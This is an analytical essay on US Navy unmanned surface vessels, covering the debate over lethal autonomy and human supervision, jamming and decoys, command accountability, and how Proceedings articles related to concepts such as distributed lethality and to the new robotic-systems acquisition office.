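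A first-year student at the Naval Academy had raised that worry two years earlier in *Drones Make It Complicated*, from the May 2017 *Proceedings*. The student asked whether an autonomous patrol boat should be able to attack a target it classifies as hostile, and what would happen if an enemy's AI could find and destroy a target within seconds while American forces waited for a person to decide. The student feared a competitive disadvantage but also wanted to hold the military to a high moral standard, and left the question open. Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert* later reported Tangredi's less hesitant view that unmanned systems in wartime will need to make lethal decisions without direct human input.

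The 2019 article uses a fatal accident to argue that poor design can make human supervision worthless. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Up to six seconds before the collision, the software could not identify with certainty what it had detected. It determined 1.3 seconds before the collision that it needed to brake, but it was not designed to brake in an emergency or to alert the person in the driver's seat, who reacted too late. That person was nominally a human on the loop, but had no useful part in the decision. If the Navy put a sailor in front of a screen in the same way, it would have someone to blame after an accident but would not have made the accident less likely.

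### When jamming cuts the link

Distance, like speed, is a reason to let a weapon act alone. Defense Daily reports that Tangredi cited the Triton, a large patrol drone that operators control from the United States, and contrasted this arrangement with a future war in which an opponent of similar technical ability would attack the control link.

Designers have to decide in advance what an armed vessel will do when jamming cuts it off from its human supervisor. If it holds fire, an enemy can disarm it with a jammer, perhaps at much less cost than sinking it. If it keeps choosing targets, it does so unsupervised just when deception is most likely, since a force that can jam a radio can probably also deploy decoys. Tangredi expects false data in a major war and also expects machines to make lethal decisions using that data, and these positions are hard to reconcile here.

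Some options fall between these extremes. The vessel could finish an attack on a ship that an operator had already selected, which would keep it semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. It could defend itself but start no attacks, or it could leave the area and try to restore contact. The 2019 author suggested fixed rules that people can inspect, such as preventing an automated weapon from arming until it had received a set number of indications that the target was hostile, one of them from a person where practicable. Rules like these would work without a radio link if the person gave that indication before the link failed.

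The commander can also limit where the vessel may attack. In the original example, only one ship in a hundred was a warship. Suppose the commander instead sends the vessel into an area that merchant ships have left, where 50 of 100 contacts are warships and none are decoys. The same classifier now flags 47.5 warships and one other ship, so about 98 percent of its alarms are right. Choosing the area improves the result far more than any likely change to the software would. This is the best argument that a commander can exercise judgment before an attack instead of during it. It holds only while the commander's information about the area is correct, and an enemy who knew the boundaries would have good reason to send decoys or civilian ships across them.

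Headquarters software can lose its connection too. *Build Human-Machine Dream Teams*, another article from the May 2017 *Proceedings*, dealt with AI for intelligence analysis at sea. It called for tools that would let ships keep working separately when an enemy cut their communications, and for analysts to learn to treat deception as a routine possibility. A ship cut off from the fleet also has fewer independent reports to check against its own, so its analysts have to be more suspicious.

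### Whether a commander can answer for a machine

If an unmanned vessel mistakes a ferry for a troopship and sinks it, the Navy can't put the vessel on trial. The 2019 *Proceedings* author asked whether the software developers would appear at the court-martial instead. The author concluded that because nobody can hold the machine accountable, the Navy must make it as free of mistakes and recklessness as possible. That would require continual testing instead of a single acceptance test, with human teams and rival AI systems trying to make the software fail.

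*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the Pentagon's Asia-Pacific security studies center in Hawaii, argues that any gap in accountability results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from AI itself. Long-range artillery and bombing had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. A navy can always decide who must authorize a system and who must answer for the result.

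This is convincing about the duty to answer for an attack. Naval officers already answer for things they didn't order or predict. The Navy may relieve a captain who was asleep when the ship ran aground. But losing a command differs from a criminal conviction, which generally requires fault, such as intent or recklessness. An officer who sends a vessel into a crowded strait, knowing that its makers tested it only in open water, may well be reckless. It is much harder to find fault with an officer who followed the rules and used an approved system if the enemy exploited a weakness nobody had found, and naming that officer as responsible in advance doesn't make the failure easier to foresee.

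A commander needs a reliable limit on how badly a weapon can go wrong. Predicting its every action isn't necessary, since nobody can do that for a sailor either. Training and experience provide some assurance about a sailor, who can also face punishment. For a machine, the assurance has to come from test results and restrictions on its use. Deception weakens the test results most, because an error rate measured without decoys is a poor guide to performance in a battle where the enemy uses them.

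Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, divides the problem into certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. In Deveraux's view, Pentagon policy has a gap on the use of these weapons, as distinct from their development. The division is useful because it spreads responsibility among people who know different things. In the ferry case, investigators could ask whether the testers had tried the software against civilian ships, who had authorized the mission, and whether the commander had kept the vessel within its limits. If all of them had done their jobs, the government would still owe the victims an explanation, but perhaps no individual would deserve punishment.

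An October 2023 *Proceedings* article suggests that AI might become as central to war as logistics. Tangredi had opened his essay with Admiral Ernest King's supposed remark that he didn't know what "logistics" was but wanted some of it. The 2023 article doubts the story, because King had served for 44 years and would have known that supplying a fleet was "commanders' business". If AI does become as central, commanders can't leave it to technicians, and an officer who has never seen how a system fails is in a poor position to accept responsibility for it.

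Handing the decision to a machine does not necessarily spare the people around it, either. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), an article in a Marine Corps University journal, examines teams that combine a machine's precision with a person's awareness of the situation. Alexander, a Navy lieutenant commander, questions the claim that autonomous weapons will shield their users, and writes of the users' "moral enmeshment" with the machine. An operator who watched the vessel sink the ferry, and could have stopped it, might feel responsible whatever the investigators decided.

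## What the Navy did with the ideas

In August 2025 two Coast Guard ensigns argued in *Proceedings* for using unmanned systems in rescue work. The next summer a Navy USV rescued the pilot and gunner of a helicopter that had come down in the Strait of Hormuz (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). Nothing suggests that the Navy was following the ensigns' advice.

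If an article changed the Navy, there should be better evidence of it than this. An official document might cite the article, or the Navy's later plans might share details with it that two people would be unlikely to think of separately. The author's position also matters, because an admiral may only be announcing a plan already made. Officials seldom say where they got an idea, so a missing citation proves little, but without one the other evidence has to be strong.

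### Distributed lethality

Distributed lethality was a great success for the magazine, judging only by dates and citations. Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden and Rear Admirals Peter Gumataotao and Peter Fanta proposed it in January 2015, and within about a year the Navy had held workshops, run a war game and set up a task force under that name.

The admirals wanted more offensive weapons on cruisers, destroyers and littoral combat ships, and even on amphibious and supply ships. The Navy would send these ships out in small, scattered groups to hunt enemy ships and submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Force Shift* (2015), the online text of the article, treats both steps as essential because using better-armed ships in the old way would waste part of the investment, and scattering ships without better weapons would put them at unacceptable risk. An enemy facing many dangerous ships would have to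 spread its surveillance and attacks more thinly.

In the admirals' example, set in the late 2020s, a littoral combat ship and two destroyers guard an abandoned island so that six Marine fighters can use its airfield. The ships could do this without aircraft from a carrier. The admirals thought the surface fleet had grown too defensive in the years after the Cold War, when no rival could challenge it at sea. They said their idea required no leap in technology and no more ships.

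In the article's opening sentence, Rowden, Gumataotao and Fanta wrote that "a shift is now under way". They were in a position to know, since Rowden commanded the Navy's surface forces, Gumataotao commanded those in the Atlantic, and Fanta ran the staff office that decides what surface ships need. Later that month, Rowden (2015) wrote in *Distributed Lethality* that the three had "introduced the idea" in the magazine and then followed it up with talks at a surface warfare symposium.

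The Naval War College held that year's third workshop on distributed lethality in October. Rowden and Fanta sponsored it, according to the college's *'Distributed Lethality' concept gains focus at NWC*. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distributed Lethality Wargame Executive Summary* (2015) followed in December. The game's sponsor had asked for a team playing the enemy to judge how well the concept would work before any fighting began. USNI News' *A Year Into Distributed Lethality, Navy Nears Fielding Improved Weapons* (2016) reported that by January 2016 the admirals could point to a good deal of analysis and to work on better weapons.

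Rowden's command also had a Distributed Lethality Task Force. In early 2016, one of its officers used the website of CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, rather than *Proceedings*, to invite short articles about the concept's risks and uses. In one of these articles, *Distributed Leathernecks*, O'Connor wrote that the Navy planned to test the concept that year with a group of three destroyers. O'Connor wanted the next group to include an amphibious ship.

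The dates, names and details match because the same men wrote the article and sponsored the work. They could have ordered the workshops without publishing it. The article may have made the plan harder to drop quietly, and it gave officers outside the admirals' staffs something to build on. The article's only unmanned systems were aircraft for scouting and relaying messages, but Gonzalez proposed extending the concept under the name "unmanned netted lethality" in *After Distributed Lethality*, another contribution to the CIMSEC series.

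An October 1985 *Proceedings* article questioned the surface fleet's dependence on carriers. Thirty years later, three admirals with the authority to act on that criticism took it up.

### Network-centric warfare

"Network-Centric Warfare", by Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, appeared in *Proceedings* in January 1998. It proposed linking a force's sensors and weapons through shared networks, so that a ship could fire at a target that only another ship's radar had detected. The Navy was already developing such a link for defense against missiles, and Cebrowski wanted to extend the principle to the whole force.

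Cebrowski had been promoting network-centric warfare for some time. *Using the War Room Process To Explore Network-Centric Warfare* (Sinex, Lilly and Harlow, 2000) records that he briefed the Naval War College on 10 June 1997, using the terms "speed of command" and "self-synchronization" without defining them. On 23 April, Admiral Jay Johnson, then the Navy's most senior officer, had called the shift to network-centric warfare the most important revolution in military affairs in 200 years. He said this in a speech at the Naval Institute, so the Institute can take some credit for the endorsement, but the article cannot, because *Proceedings* printed it eight months later.

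The article did influence at least one group of readers, Sinex and colleagues at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory that was studying the concept when the article came out. Their team had been arguing about whether fast command would require automation, which some feared could lead to firing on the wrong target. They write that an early 1998 article by Cebrowski and Garstka, almost certainly the one in *Proceedings*, resolved the issue by asserting that the lower levels of command did need automation. It also defined speed of command as the process of turning better information into a competitive advantage. The assertion did little to answer the fear about wrong targets, but it gave the team a definite position to work from.

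Other readers objected in the magazine itself. Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, criticized Cebrowski and Garstka for predicting that networks would give their owner total dominance in battle and for supporting that prediction with studies of businesses. A year after the original article, the magazine ran "The Seven Deadly Sins of Network-Centric Warfare", according to the contents list in GG Archives' *US Naval Institute Proceedings* (1999).

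The concept entered official documents anyway. In 2001 the Department of Defense sent Congress a report on it, including a section that connected it to Joint Vision 2020, the Pentagon's statement of how the services should fight together. In AFCEA's summary of the report, better networks lead to more shared information and then to a shared picture of the battle. That picture speeds up command and lets units coordinate among themselves instead of waiting for orders, which is called self-synchronization. The points AFCEA lists do not include automated command. Cebrowski later became director of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation and signed the foreword to its official guide, *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. In the foreword, he pointed to progress in Afghanistan and Iraq.

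This idea's distinctive vocabulary makes it easier to trace than most, but Cebrowski also spread that vocabulary himself. He had run command and communications for both the Joint Staff and the Navy before he took over transformation. The article probably helped by explaining the concept to people who had never heard the briefing. Navy officials still use similar language. In April 2026 Rebecca Gassler, then in charge of buying the Navy's robotic systems, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that defense against drones was "not a platform problem" but one of connecting sensors, decisions and weapons.

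### An office for autonomy

Captain Sharif Calfee's proposal is a better test, because he had no power to carry it out himself. *Proceedings* published his article "The Navy Needs an Autonomy Project Office" in December 2018. Calfee had commanded a destroyer and was on a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank. He had spent eight months studying the Navy's research on unmanned systems and had interviewed more than 160 experts from over 50 organizations.

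He found plenty of talent but little coordination. Nearly two-thirds of the research organizations were working on navigation, often separately. The Navy was devoting the fewest resources to testing and to mission autonomy, the AI that controls the whole system, although he thought these needed the most work. Researchers described prototypes that the Navy had shelved without evaluating, and complained about how officials interpreted Directive 3000.09.

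Calfee proposed a new office modeled on those that had developed the Navy's nuclear reactors, its submarine-launched ballistic missiles and the Aegis air defense system. A vice admiral would direct it for eight to ten years. It would have 12 divisions, including one each for mission autonomy, testing and contact with the fleet. It would control research funding but would not set up its own laboratories.

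Calfee made the case at greater length in a May 2021 CSBA report, *Delivering Advanced Unmanned Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence for Naval Superiority*. By then Congress had ordered the Navy to put an existing official in charge of acquiring autonomous technology. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Delivering Advanced Autonomous Unmanned Systems and AI for Naval Superiority* (2021), a short notice of the report, called his plan a radical departure and found it unclear how the office he proposed would fit with that official. The Navy had its own Unmanned Campaign Plan, which the Department of the Navy (2021) described to Congress that March as its comprehensive strategy.

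The reorganization came four years later. In March 2025 the GAO, Congress's audit office, used the title of a classified report to call on the Navy to address "leadership and organizational challenges" in its robotic systems. On 3 September Navy Secretary John Phelan ordered the consolidation, according to Defense Daily's *SECNAV Establishes New Robotic And Autonomous Systems Program Office, Consolidating Portfolios*. His order created the Portfolio Acquisition Executive for Robotic and Autonomous Systems (PAE RAS), a post Gassler was the first to hold. Defense Daily's *Navy's New Unmanned Acquisition Office Set To Absorb 66 Programs* reported that the draft plan moved 66 programs from 18 offices into six. The newsletter Defense Tech and Acquisition added that the new executive would report directly to the Navy's acquisition chief. Gassler and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the director of surface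 warfare, explained the office's approach to senators in a joint statement in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026).

| Feature | Calfee's proposal, 2018 | PAE RAS, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Direct research and deliver prototypes | Buy working systems for the fleet quickly |
| Coverage | Air, surface and undersea | Air, surface and undersea, plus ground in the draft plan |
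| Structure | 12 divisions, mostly by technical field | Six planned offices, four of them by type of vehicle |
| Head | Vice admiral for eight to ten years | Civilian executive |
| Reports to | The Navy's acquisition chief and its second most senior officer | The Navy's acquisition chief |
| Prototypes | The office develops and evaluates them | Companies bring their own vessels and demonstrate them at sea |
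| Link to the fleet | A liaison division | Joint work with the staff that sets requirements |

Both designs put one leader in charge of scattered efforts, but they are based on different assumptions about the technology. Calfee wanted the Navy to direct research it had neglected. Gassler told the committee that the technology had matured and that "the constraint is no longer engineering". Her office had canceled an earlier competition for medium USVs and was setting up a marketplace instead. A company that completes a demonstration at sea can win a production contract without further competition, and the Navy hopes to have the first vessels in fiscal year 2027.

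Buying mission autonomy makes sense if industry has solved it since 2018, but a supplier's demonstration does not replace the kind of testing that Calfee found neglected.

The office also has not had the stable leadership Calfee wanted. On 5 August 2026, eleven months after Phelan's order, the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, named Christopher Miller its acting head. Miller also took a new post above it that combines development, requirements and purchasing, and reports to the official performing the under secretary's duties. This moved the Navy somewhat closer to Calfee's idea of one office with broad authority. But the announcement, carried in Seapower Magazine as *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), credited the Navy's existing office for submarines as the model.

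Gassler and Trinque do not mention Calfee in their statement. Senator Rick Scott, who chaired the April hearing, credited Phelan with noticing that the work was spread over too many offices. Others had seen similar problems before Calfee, who quoted a 2017 advisory committee on the bureaucratic barriers facing unmanned systems. The long delay also counts against direct influence. Scott said that in 2025 the Navy still planned to cut all funding for small USVs and keep studying medium ones until it considered starting a program in 2029.

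Calfee therefore seems to have anticipated the new organization without causing it. His interviews may have spread the idea among people who later helped design PAE RAS, but the public documents contain no evidence of that.

### Stronger pressures than an article

Money from Congress is easier to trace. Scott told the committee that lawmakers had decided to "drag the Navy forward" with $5 billion for unmanned maritime systems, including $3.6 billion for USVs. As a senator, Scott has reason to credit Congress, but the Navy could not have bought the vessels without the money. He also said the Navy had been slow to learn from the war in Ukraine.

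The Pentagon was also pushing for unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* set up a manager for all the services and argued that adversaries were producing unmanned systems by the millions. China's larger fleet made cheap additional vessels attractive. The analyst Stacie Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that the Navy was turning to uncrewed systems partly because its shrinking fleet could not meet demand. Companies had invested enough of their own money for Gassler's office to stop paying for prototypes.

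The growth in small USVs shows that an article may have little influence against pressures like these. Tangredi's 2024 prize essay opposed Replicator, the Pentagon's drone program, but according to Scott, the program forced the Navy to buy small USVs. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy had four at the start of 2025 and nearly 400 by the end of the year.

### Squadrons, careers and a first deployment

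The Navy now has units and careers built around unmanned vessels. Unmanned Surface Vessel (USV) Squadron 1, at Port Hueneme in California, operates the medium USVs through smaller divisions. *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour* (Davidson, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Lieutenant Commander Chris Rodman finished a tour as the first commander of one of these divisions. Rodman's team operated *Sea Hunter* and supported trials of *Defiant*, an experimental ship designed never to carry a crew.

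The division commands are part of a career path called Surface Warfare Officer – Unmanned. Two ensigns have become the first junior officers to complete its twelve-month tour with the squadron, according to the US Navy. The Miami Herald reported in April 2026 that enlisted sailors can become robotics warfare specialists, a job the Navy had created about two years earlier. It also described three new drone divisions in San Diego, where developers were concentrating on 16-foot boats costing less than $1 million each. These careers may matter as much as the boats because they give some officers a professional interest in making the vessels work.

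Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, has given unmanned surface vessels (USVs) a place in the fleet through a concept called tailored forces. Under his Fighting Instructions, commanders would add groups of cheaper systems to the main battle force to meet a particular need. Gassler and Trinque compare the USVs to the Navy's Scouting Force of a century ago, whose cruisers and destroyers searched ahead of the battleships. USVs would scout, screen, and harass and wear down the enemy, while crewed warships directed them and delivered most of the firepower.

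The tailored forces concept clearly resembles distributed lethality, since both spread weapons over more vessels. Fanta in 2015 and Trinque in 2026 held the same post. But the 2015 article was about making better use of ships the Navy already had or planned, whereas tailored forces depend on buying many new ones.

The first large trial came in October 2026. Cao announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group had deployed on 8 October with a medium USV, the first time a carrier group had taken an unmanned vessel of that size. Breaking Defense's *No longer 'experimental'* (2026) had reported in January that two medium USVs would deploy during the year, one of them with a carrier group. In February the commander of surface forces identified it as the *Roosevelt* group, and Defense Daily's *Navy To Test Unmanned Tailored Force Pairings With Roosevelt Strike Group* (2026) described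 the pairing as a test of tailored forces.

The Navy would not tell Vincent which vessel it had sent. According to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026), it may be *Seahawk*, *Sea Hunter*'s sister ship, which had practiced refueling from a destroyer in September. If so, the Navy ordered it in 2017, a year before Calfee's article. *Seahawk* was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021 and carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. Cao asked his audience to "imagine having more guns out there" but did not say that the deployed vessel had any.

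A week before the announcement, Caudle himself had said that distance in the Pacific was an obstacle. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reported the remark and added that if crewed ships control the USVs, an enemy who sinks one of those ships may also disable its USVs.
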